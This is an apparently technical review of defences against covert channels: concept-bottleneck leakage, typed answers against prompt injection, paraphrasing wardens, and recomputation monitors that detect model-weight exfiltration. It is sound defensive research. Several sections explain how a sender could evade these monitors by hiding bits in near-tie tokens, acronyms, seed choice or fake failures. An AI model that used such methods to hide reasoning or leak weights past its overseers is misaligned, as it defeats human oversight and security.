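Even a trusted reader can miss a hidden code, so a designer may prefer to limit how much information the channel can carry. The designer can round the concept scores, penalise extra information during training, add noise, or restrict answers to a short list. These measures can also remove information the receiver needs, so they often reduce accuracy. They differ most in whether they still work against a sender that tries to get around them.

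### Rounding the scores

Much of the extra information in a soft concept is in its decimals, so the simplest remedy is to round each score to a yes or a no. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, using the digit task of Mahinpei and colleagues, where a predictor must tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts that are always false. The predictor was right 67.3% of the time with unrounded scores and 50.5% of the time, about chance, with rounded ones.

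Rounding also removes information about the encoder's confidence, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a yes. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for one of two classes, so the encoder's uncertainty reveals the class. Accuracy was 99.7% with graded scores and 51.9% with rounded ones. To recover the confidence information, they ran the encoder many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounded the scores after each run, and averaged the results. The average reflects confidence because the rounded score varies between runs when the encoder is uncertain. Accuracy rose to 95.2% on the artificial data and stayed at chance on the digits.

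Under the paired-input rule, these averages contain leaked information, although Lockhart and colleagues conclude that they contain none. Two inputs with the same true concept produce different averages, and the predictor uses the difference. A designer who wants to keep the encoder's confidence has to count it as part of the permitted release.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give two reasons why hard concepts reduce accuracy. The first is that the list of concepts may be incomplete. They measure this with a completeness score,

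*C* = *I*(*y*;*c*) / *I*(*y*;*c*,*x*),

which is the share of the available information about the answer *y* that the true concepts *c* contain. If it is below 1, predicting the concepts better cannot supply what the list lacks.

The second reason is that an ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 50%. Havasi and colleagues' hard model, like Park's, averages predictions over random yes-or-no draws, and it uses 200 of them. A quarter of the draws describe an animal with both fur and scales, and another quarter an animal with neither. The label predictor was not trained on such animals, so its predictions for them are unreliable. A soft model can learn what a pair of scores near 0.5 means.

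Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, with each prediction depending on the values already drawn:

*p*(*c*|*x*) = *p*(*c*₁|*x*) · *p*(*c*₂|*x*,*c*₁) · *p*(*c*₃|*x*,*c*₁,*c*₂) · …

Once this *autoregressive* model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. The tests used the CUB bird dataset and hospital records, where the task is to predict a patient's early warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Both concept lists are complete. Concept accuracy here means getting every concept right, so it is much lower than the usual per-concept average.

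| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: answer right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

On the hospital records, hard concepts lowered performance by about one percentage point, and the autoregressive model more than made up the loss. The bird results are harder to compare, because the hard models had a more powerful label predictor and trained for 150 or 200 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the soft models. Correcting concepts by hand improved both hard models but soon made the sequential and joint soft models worse. The autoregressive model is slower to train, taking 173 seconds per pass through the hospital records, compared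 with 27 for the ordinary hard model.

On the CUB bird dataset, the autoregressive model got all 112 concepts right about as often as it got the species right. It probably recognises the species from the photograph and the first few concepts, then fills in the rest from what that species usually looks like. Fewer errors leave less room for hidden information, but like other encoders trained on CUB, the model may predict "black wing" correctly without using the wing in the photograph.

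Averaging over many draws also weakens the limit hard concepts are supposed to provide. In 200 draws, a concept can come up "yes" anywhere from 0 to 200 times, so its slot can carry up to 7.65 bits, or about 3.4 after allowing for the randomness of the draws. Havasi and colleagues train the encoder and the predictor separately on true labels, so training rewards neither for using this capacity. A designer who wants a firm limit of one bit per concept has to give the predictor a single yes or no for each concept.

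### Penalising extra information

Rounding leaves the encoder's training unchanged. Almudévar and colleagues change the training itself, because the usual loss does not penalise a score for containing extra information. For each photograph, their minimal concept bottleneck model minimises

*L* = −log *q*(*y*|*z*) − β Σⱼ log *q*(*c*ⱼ|*z*ⱼ) + γ Σⱼ *D*(*p*(*z*ⱼ|*x*) ‖ *q*(*z*ⱼ|*c*ⱼ)),

where *z* is the list of scores and β and γ set the weight of each part. The first term is the error on the answer and the second the error on the concepts, as in ordinary joint training. The third term is new. It is the relative entropy between the distribution of a score for this photograph and the distribution that the concept alone would predict.

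The encoder adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The predicted distribution has the same standard deviation and is centred on 3 if the concept is true and on −3 if it is false. The new term is then half the squared distance between the score before noise and that centre, in nats. This penalty pulls the "black wing" score of every black-winged bird towards 3, whatever else the photograph shows.

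The penalty limits leakage because

*I*(*z*ⱼ;*x*|*c*ⱼ) = E[*D*(*p*(*z*ⱼ|*x*) ‖ *q*(*z*ⱼ|*c*ⱼ))] − E[*D*(*p*(*z*ⱼ|*c*ⱼ) ‖ *q*(*z*ⱼ|*c*ⱼ))].

The left side is the leakage, meaning the information in the score beyond its concept, and the first term on the right is the average penalty. The last term is a relative entropy, which cannot be negative, so the leakage is at most the average penalty. Since the noise in each slot is independent, the whole message leaks at most the sum of the slots' average penalties. For example, if every score is 0.5 away from its target, each slot leaks at most 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits, and 112 slots leak at most about 20 bits.

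Almudévar and colleagues tried three penalty strengths. Leakage in the table is what the scores reveal about task-relevant features outside the concept list, beyond what the concepts themselves reveal. It is measured as the share of the uncertainty about those features that this extra information removes.

| Penalty | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
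|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

Shapes3D consists of computer-generated images of an object in a room, and the task is to name the object's shape. With the low penalty, measured leakage is only 2.5%, yet the model names every shape correctly. The most heavily penalised model names about 30% correctly, so the lightly penalised model's scores must still contain nearly all the missing information. The measurement probably misses it because it tests for floor colour and wall colour separately, while the shape depends on their combination.

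On CIFAR-10, even the high penalty removed only about a twentieth of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. They also used much smaller values of γ on CIFAR-10 than on the artificial images, which may partly explain the small reduction.

The penalty worked best on information the task did not need. In the ordinary Shapes3D model, the scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which is unrelated to its shape. Every penalty strength reduced this to zero. Keeping such information does not improve performance on the task, so even a small penalty is enough to remove it.

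Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise a different quantity. Their training aims to maximise

*I*(*Z*;*C*) + *I*(*C*;*Y*) − β *I*(*X*;*C*),

where *X* is the photograph, *Z* the encoder's internal summary of it, *C* the predicted concepts and *Y* the answer. The last term counts all the information about the photograph in the concept layer, including the permitted release. The first two terms are meant to protect the useful part.

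Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a neural network, so Galliamov and colleagues use two approximations. The bounded version replaces most of the terms with prediction errors and estimates the entropy of the concepts. The estimator version estimates *I*(*X*;*C*) directly and treats the entropies of the concepts and answers as constants. These are the accuracies for jointly trained models with soft concepts:

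| Dataset | No penalty | Bounded version | Estimator version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| aPY (more varied photographs) | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

Both versions also lowered a score for impurity within individual concepts on CUB, from 4.69 to about 2.0. The method therefore seems to reduce leakage without the loss of accuracy that Almudévar and colleagues found.

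It is less clear that the penalty works by narrowing the channel. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary models sometimes kept less information about the photograph than penalised ones did. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful details too, and that selective compression matters more than the total amount. They also tried six values of β, which sets the strength of the penalty, but the results were inconclusive. Some of the improvement may therefore come from other changes to the model, such as the variational approximation the method requires.

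Both penalties restrain ordinary training, in which the encoder is optimised only to reduce the loss. A sender that optimised against them could exploit the fact that they are averages, just as it could hide a rare burst of errors in an average error rate. In a minimal model for the birds, a wrong score at the opposite target adds 18 nats, so an ordinary error rate of 3% contributes about 60 nats per photograph. Getting half of the concepts wrong on one photograph in 10,000 would raise that average by only 0.1 nats.

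The penalty also applies only during training, so nothing in the design keeps the scores near 3 and −3 afterwards. A slot can carry up to ½ log₂(1 + *s*²/σ²) bits, where *s* is the typical size of a score and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This limit is 1.7 bits for scores of about 3 and 8.2 bits for scores of about 300. An estimate of mutual information can also miss a pseudorandom code completely.

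### Adding noise

Noise can limit how much a sender transmits, however the sender was trained, if the designer adds the noise outside the encoder and fixes the range of the signal. The simplest method is to flip each hard concept at random with probability *q*, which lowers the capacity of its slot from 1 bit to 1 − *H*(*q*). With *q* at 25%, each slot can carry 0.19 bits, so the 112 slots together can carry at most 21 bits per photograph instead of 112. Sending a random 128-bit key reliably would then take at least seven photographs instead of two.

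The noise also damages the permitted release. At this rate, an average of 28 of the 112 concepts reach the label predictor with the wrong value, even if the encoder predicted them all correctly. To bring the whole layer below one bit, the designer would have to flip more than 44% of the values, which would leave the predictor with almost no usable information. The monitor can avoid this damage by reading the concepts before the noise is added.

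A sender can overcome the noise by repeating each hidden bit. If noise flips 25% of bits, a receiver who gets one copy reads it correctly 75% of the time. If the sender puts the same bit into 25 slots, the receiver can take a majority vote, which has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong because noise would have to flip at least 13 of the copies. The copies can all be in one photograph or spread over 25 photographs.

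Repetition doesn't raise the capacity. It uses 25 slots to deliver one bit, and a better code could get closer to the 4.7 bits those slots can carry. Noise therefore slows a leak without stopping it, and does little to protect a short secret.

Even if the receiver cannot predict the noise, it may be able to average it out and recover the original values by having the same photograph processed repeatedly with fresh noise each time. The designer should therefore draw the noise only once for each input.

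### Restricting answers to a fixed list

Designers of software agents face a similar problem with a more hostile sender. An attacker may plant instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads, which is known as *prompt injection*. One defence splits the agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools, and a privileged model, which uses the tools but never sees the text. The quarantined model is the sender, and the attacker may control it completely.

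The privileged model often needs to know something about the text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model return only a whole number, a decimal number, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list, none of which can contain a written instruction.

A finite list of permitted answers sets a known limit on the information in each answer. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes an ordinary program, placed between the model and the rest of the system, that restricts each message to one of |*D*| permitted values or one other outcome. Each message then carries at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits. If the other outcome is an error signal, the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because the sender can also choose to cause an error.

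This ceiling is the same however much the sender has read. *L3M* (2026), a design for self-improving agents, gives the example of a private component that picks one option from a public menu. With 256 options, the choice reveals at most 8 bits, even if the component read an entire payroll to make it. The amount read sets a separate limit. An agent that has read only 64 bytes of private data can leak at most 64 bytes, even if it sends two 50-byte requests.

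Jacob and colleagues tested typed answers on three agents. In every case the attacks stopped working, but one of the agents became much less useful:

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
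| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent's task requires little information from the untrusted text. Its quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10, in whole numbers, for favourability and relevance. That allows 121 combinations, or 6.9 bits per review. The privileged model receives only the median of each score across all reviews and the number of reviews, so a single malicious review has little influence.

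A bug report is harder to reduce to a few values. The quarantined model picks one of 52 kinds of bug, which takes 5.7 bits, and lists the places in the code that may be involved. In a project with 5,000 files of 1,000 lines each, each place, given as a file number and two line numbers, can carry 32 bits, and the list may include several. The privileged model still doesn't receive the explanation in the original report, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to this loss.

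Sending only numbers protects against prompt injection, because a model is unlikely to obey a number as if it were an instruction, but it does not make the channel narrow. A whole number with enough digits can encode any text, and a receiver that shares a code with the sender could decode it. To limit hidden information, the designer has to fix the range of each number and the length of each list.

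Microsoft's FIDES system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), makes capacity part of its security rules. It labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Ordinary code updates these labels as the data moves and checks them before each tool call. FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the privileged model needs information from the text, it can query a quarantined model and specify the form of the answer.

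The forms are ranked by how much information they can carry, from a true or false at the bottom, through a choice from a list, to free text at the top. A rule can then allow the agent to act on a true or false from an untrusted email, because this limits the email's influence to one bit. For example, the privileged model may get a true or false for whether an email contains a meeting request. If it is true, the quarantined model writes the details into another variable, and the calendar tool receives them without the privileged model reading them.

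Costa and colleagues show that this kind of label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any fixed sequence of actions, changing the secret data does not change what those actions write to public places. It does not limit what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of actions. For example, an agent could satisfy it and still leak one bit by posting "Good morning" publicly only on days when a secret email mentions a merger. Noninterference would forbid this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because the agent could hardly take any public action after reading a secret. Their analysis also leaves out signals sent through timing.

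Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An unprotected agent fell for 152 attacks. FIDES fell for none with its rules switched on, once Costa and colleagues had checked by hand the few attacks that the benchmark counted as successful and ruled them out. When there was no attack, FIDES using GPT-4o completed 41 to 59% of tasks in the four settings, compared with 70 to 99% for the unprotected agent. It did better with o1, a stronger model. Costa and colleagues left the restricted answer forms out of these tests because most of the tasks did not need them. The results therefore support the labels and rules, while the experiments of Jacob and colleagues are better evidence for typed answers.

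Even with a limit on the number of bits in an answer, an attacker who controls the quarantined model can choose any of the permitted answers, including a false one. One bit is enough to do harm if it decides whether the agent pays an invoice. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception.

### Which limits hold for any sender

Of these measures, a fixed list of messages enforced by ordinary code gives the strongest guarantee. It holds on every input, whatever the sender's goal or ability, as long as the designer also counts errors and limits how many messages the sender can send and when. Hard concepts give the same guarantee if only one yes or no per concept gets through.

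Noise comes second. It also limits any sender, provided that the signal's range is fixed and the receiver cannot predict the noise. However, the limit is on how much information gets through reliably over many uses, so a single guess may still succeed.

A trained penalty gives the weakest guarantee, because it covers only the model's average behavior on the data used to measure it. It may still reduce accidental leakage more than a ceiling does. A layer of 112 hard concepts has a firm ceiling of 112 bits, far more than a bird classifier needs, and a penalty can discourage the encoder from using the excess.

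The designer could also lower the ceiling itself by using a simple program to replace each message with the nearest valid combination of concepts. The CUB labels contain at most 200 such combinations, one for each species, so this would cut the ceiling from 112 bits to 7.64. But the encoder would then in effect only select a species. The layer would display that species' standard description, so a crow with a white patch on its wing would appear as an ordinary crow.

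## Rewriting or recomputing messages in transit

A program that replaces each message with the nearest valid combination of concepts is what security researchers call an *active warden*. It alters every message, whether or not the sender has hidden anything, keeping the open meaning and trying to destroy anything else the message carries. An overseer with a trusted copy of the sender can instead recompute each message and look for any difference from what the sender sent.

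### Wardens who change the wording

Postal censors were active wardens long before computers. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes how censors deleted the X's that lovers put in letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments, and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The code evidently depended on the choice of word, so the rewording broke the code and also revealed that there was one.

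Anderson and Petitcolas argue that a warden can block a hidden channel completely if the warden knows as well as the sender does which changes preserve the meaning, and if the meaning separates cleanly from the choices that carry the code. The warden can then make those choices at random. For example, if each of 20 sentences has two equally acceptable wordings, a warden who tosses a coin for each sentence cuts the capacity of those choices from 20 bits to zero.

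The second condition often fails. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a short story that carries a hidden message in the places it mentions and their order. The writer can tie the places so closely to the plot that a censor cannot change them without rewriting the whole story.

In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built a warden for network traffic. Published standards define what each field in a network message means, which makes it possible to determine what the warden can change without disrupting communication. Fisk and colleagues call a level of accuracy that users still accept but that destroys hidden messages *minimal requisite fidelity*. A warden can eliminate some hidden channels entirely where the format has strict rules, but pictures have no such rules, so the warden can only add as much noise to them as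 people will tolerate.

A text bottleneck, like a picture, has no strict format. A list of hard concepts has one, but the warden still cannot clean it completely, because the sender may hide information in its choice of which concepts to get wrong. To correct those errors, the warden would need the true concepts.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design, in which a warden at the exit of an AI data centre would help inspectors check compliance with a future treaty. Similar monitoring of nuclear arms treaties inspired Simmons's prisoners. The warden sets padding to zero and releases data on a fixed schedule, which limits signals in the timing. Some fields have to be unpredictable for security, and anyone who chose their values could use them to send messages. To prevent this, the operator and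 the inspector each commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and the warden combines the two to fill those fields.

### How much rewriting is enough

*Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) models information hiding as a game between a sender and an attacker, here the warden. The sender distorts an innocent message to hide information in it, and the attacker distorts the result to destroy that information. Each is allowed only a limited amount of distortion. The hiding capacity is the rate the sender can achieve when both sides play optimally.

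In the simplest case, the innocent message is a long list of fair random bits. The sender may change a share *D*₁ of them and the warden a share *D*₂. Suppose first that the receiver also has the original list. The capacity then follows in three steps:

1. The receiver compares the list it gets with the original. A bit looks changed if either the sender or the warden changed it, but not if both did. The probability of this is *D*₁ ⋆ *D*₂ = *D*₁(1 − *D*₂) + *D*₂(1 − *D*₁).
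2. The pattern of visible changes therefore has an entropy of at most *H*(*D*₁ ⋆ *D*₂) per bit.
3. The warden's random changes account for *H*(*D*₂) of this, and the sender can use only the rest.

The capacity per bit is therefore

*C* = *H*(*D*₁ ⋆ *D*₂) − *H*(*D*₂),

the formula that *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* gives for this case.

A label predictor does not have the true concepts, so it is more like a receiver without the original list. Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, give the capacity for that case. It is *H*(*D*₁) − *H*(*D*₂) if the sender may change enough bits. If not, the sender does best to leave part of the list alone and concentrate its changes in the rest. The table shows both capacities for a sender that may change 10% of the bits:

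| Share the warden changes | Hidden bits per 1,000, receiver has the original | Hidden bits per 1,000, receiver lacks the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 469 | 469 |
| 10% | 211 | 138 |
| 25% | 70 | 41 |
| 40% | 11 | 6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A warden who changes as many bits as the sender does leaves 45% of the covert channel's capacity if the receiver has the original message, and 29% if the receiver doesn't. To remove all of the capacity, the warden must change half the bits at random, which also destroys the open message.

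Noise works better when combined with an accuracy check. Flipping a quarter of the values in a hard concept slot leaves a capacity of 0.19 bits if the sender can use the slot freely. If a monitor also limits the sender's error rate to 10%, and the true concepts behave like fair coin flips, the capacity falls to about 0.04 bits.

The warden is much more effective when the message contains synonyms, because it can change nearly every word without changing the meaning. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* extends the game to such messages. In its two-symbol example, the hiding capacity is zero if both symbols have the same meaning and only the meaning gets through.

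Codes that are hard to detect can be easy to destroy. A sender may spread each hidden bit over a group of symbols so that it can choose the least noticeable change in the group. But the warden can then reverse the bit by changing any one of those symbols. If the warden changes 10% of symbols at random, a hidden bit that depends on one symbol survives 90% of the time, but one that depends on ten survives only 55% of the time, which is little better than chance.

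In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found a related weakness in codes without a secret key. The number of changes a warden needs to break such a code grows no faster than the square root of the message's length. A message 100 times longer needs at most about ten times as many changes, so spreading a hidden message over more text makes it more fragile. This may help against codes that arise in ordinary training, since they are unlikely to depend on a key.

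### Paraphrasing by a weaker model

A language model can act as the warden for text by paraphrasing it. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They wrote programs that made a language model, usually GPT-4, answer a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. They chose a weaker model as the paraphraser because it was less likely to recognise a code and preserve it.

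If the decoder recovers an *n*-bit string exactly in a fraction *f* of cases, the channel carries roughly *f* × *n* bits per answer, so a 30-bit string recovered 5% of the time counts as 1.5 bits. In almost every test, fewer than 2 bits per answer survived. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that paraphrasing and penalties for suspicious answers would together make it very difficult to hide more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

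The penalties are necessary because a paraphraser may mistake a code for content. In one scheme, the sender hid its string in invented acronyms, which the paraphraser often kept. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each detect an *n*-bit code with probability *q*, independently. The code gets through when only the decoder detects it, so the channel carries about *n* × *q*(1 − *q*) bits per answer. With *n* = 30 and *q* = 1/2, that is 7.5 bits. A second model therefore rated how suspicious each answer looked. A version of the scheme that avoided suspicious answers still got an average of 2 bits through.

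Paraphrasing barely affected the quality of maths answers, but lowered performance on open-ended questions by 8%. It added about 5% to the price of using GPT-4 and 50% to the waiting time.

The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is now mainly of historical interest. It describes simple codes and the models of 2023, and was never an upper limit for every possible sender. Roger and Greenblatt warned that training might produce better codes than people could write. Even at 3 bits per kilobyte, 43 kilobytes of text could carry a 128-bit key.

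Roger and Greenblatt also expected that some choices would be too hard for a weaker model to change, such as which example illustrates an idea or the order of steps in a program. They suggested penalising unusual choices, such as not using the standard example.

The later loan-summary experiment by Anwar and colleagues supports this, since codes carried by content survived even heavy rewriting. The result is consistent with the estimate of 3 bits per kilobyte, because each summary carried only one hidden bit. Paraphrasing can keep the rate low and still let through the one fact that decides a loan.

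### Recomputing the message

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same text. If the sender picks a different word to carry a code, the message will not match the recomputed text.

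This works only if the sender cannot choose the seed. Otherwise, it might try many seeds and keep the text that best suits its code.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg and colleagues, uses recomputation to guard against the theft of a model's weights. An attacker who controls the server that runs the model could smuggle out the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. To prevent this, a separate trusted server rechecks a random sample of answers. It can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times as efficient as writing it token by token. The sample can also be fairly small. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

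In practice, recomputed text doesn't match the original perfectly. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with how many requests the server handles at once. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were this close. The verifier has to accept either token in such cases, so a sender can hide information in the choice. If 2% of tokens offer a choice of two, the sender can send about 0.02 bits per token.

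Rinberg and colleagues also calculated a more cautious limit from the tokens their verifier would accept. The verifier scores how plausibly rounding could explain each token, given the seed. It also checks whether a low-scoring token is among the model's most probable choices. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens.

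For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the accepted answers could carry less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. The false-positive rate is given as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. Kezins (2026) later tested a more active attacker in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* and found a slowdown closer to 100 times than 200.

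The factor of 200 also depends on comparing against the theoretical maximum, which is about 17 bits per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Only gibberish could reach that rate. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, answers by Llama 2 had about 0.6 bits of entropy per character, or roughly 2.5 bits per token at four characters each. If other models are similar and a thief's text already has to look normal, recomputation slows the thief by a factor of only about 25 to 30.

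The method assumes that the verifier and its records are secure, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the verifier will check, and that the attacker cannot leak information another way, such as through the timing of answers.

### Adding up weak evidence

A sender can hide so little in each answer that no single answer looks suspicious. The overseer then has to combine evidence from many answers, but an ordinary test repeated after every answer will eventually give a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this problem with a running score that works like a series of bets.

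The monitor first uses trusted answers to estimate how often an ordinary answer contains a mismatch that rounding does not easily explain. It starts with a score of 1 and, before each new answer, bets that such a mismatch will occur, at odds that are fair if the sender is honest. Suppose 10% of ordinary answers contain such a mismatch. At the largest permitted bet, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. For an honest sender, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest sender's score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If a dishonest sender produces such mismatches in half of its answers, the score typically reaches 200 after 10 or 11 answers.

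The real test averages seven scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, including the risk that the monitor misjudges the ordinary rates. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and equipment stay the same as during calibration.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the method on four models. Against a sender that did not know the seed, it typically raised an alarm after 6 to 14 answers and never missed. A sender that knew the seed could work out where the near-ties were and hide information only there. Each such sender ran at three rates, and the table shows how many of 1,000 resampled series raised an alarm within 250 answers:

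| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.018 bits: 46% | 0.036 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits per token: 6% | 0.026 bits: 100% | 0.047 bits: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits per token: 0% | 0.024 bits: 0% | 0.046 bits: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.017 bits: 0% | 0.030 bits: 0% |

The sender could hide messages more easily in the last two models' output because rounding changed about 1.7% of their tokens even in honest use, compared with about 0.5% for the other two. At the highest rate, 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for sixteen 128-bit keys, without raising an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates may make stealing a whole model slow but do not protect small secrets.

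They also tested a simpler rule, based on Rinberg and colleagues' verifier, that raises an alarm at the first token in its most suspicious class. It gave false alarms in nearly every honest series and missed every sender without the seed. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence across tokens. The results for the two kinds of sender suggest that a more useful precaution is to have a separate trusted program make the random choices, so that the sender doesn't have the seed.

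### A small leak from a large data centre

Even a small leak per token becomes large when a model writes enough text. Cankaya and colleagues start from the results of Rinberg and colleagues, which imply a limit of about 0.1 bits per token, and consider a data centre with 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second.

A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so it could leak in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every processor is fully busy and the attacker controls all the output. Without any checking, the theft would take about 20 minutes at 17 bits per token.

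Rinberg and colleagues estimated that stealing a model of the same size would take more than 200 days, because they assumed about one terabyte of traffic a day. The data centre in the newer estimate produces over 70 times as much. An overseer therefore needs to know the total volume of text as well as how much leaks per token.

The best remedy would be to remove the rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues point out that using the same hardware, software and grouping of requests can already give identical results, and that DeepSeek has released software designed to do this for a large production model. Rinberg and colleagues suggest an easier measure, a fixed rule for near-ties, such as always taking the token that comes first alphabetically.

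Perfect recomputation would still leave some smaller channels. For example, an operator could fake a hardware failure and send a signal through the point where the answer breaks off. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each fake failure could carry 13 bits. A data centre of this size might have 96 genuine failures a day, and the same number of fake ones would carry about 1,200 bits a day. That is far too little to steal a model, but enough to leak nine 128-bit keys.

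### When the model itself uses a code

Recomputation shows that the stated model produced the text, but the model could still be hiding a code in it. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not defend against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

The same is true of the leaks that training creates in a concept bottleneck. If a bird encoder scores a black wing at 0.83 to signal something about the beak, a trusted copy will also produce 0.83. In the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, a trusted copy with the same seed would write the same summary token for token, including the wording that conveys the applicant's nationality.

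Recomputation can still help an overseer find such a code, because fixing the seed removes the sender's random variation. The overseer can change only the nationality in a loan application and run the model again with the same seed. If nationality has no influence on the summary, the two texts should be identical apart from near-ties. A clear difference proves that nationality affected the text, but not that the receiver can use the difference.

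An overseer could also combine the two defences by recomputing each message to check that the stated model wrote it, then having a trusted program paraphrase it before delivery. This would catch most tampering by the server and disrupt many codes that depend on wording. But if the model has learned to stress savings for applicants of one nationality and debts for those of another, recomputing the message would reproduce that emphasis, and a faithful paraphrase would keep it. To limit this kind of code, the designer has to restrict what the message may contain, for example by allowing only answers from a fixed list.
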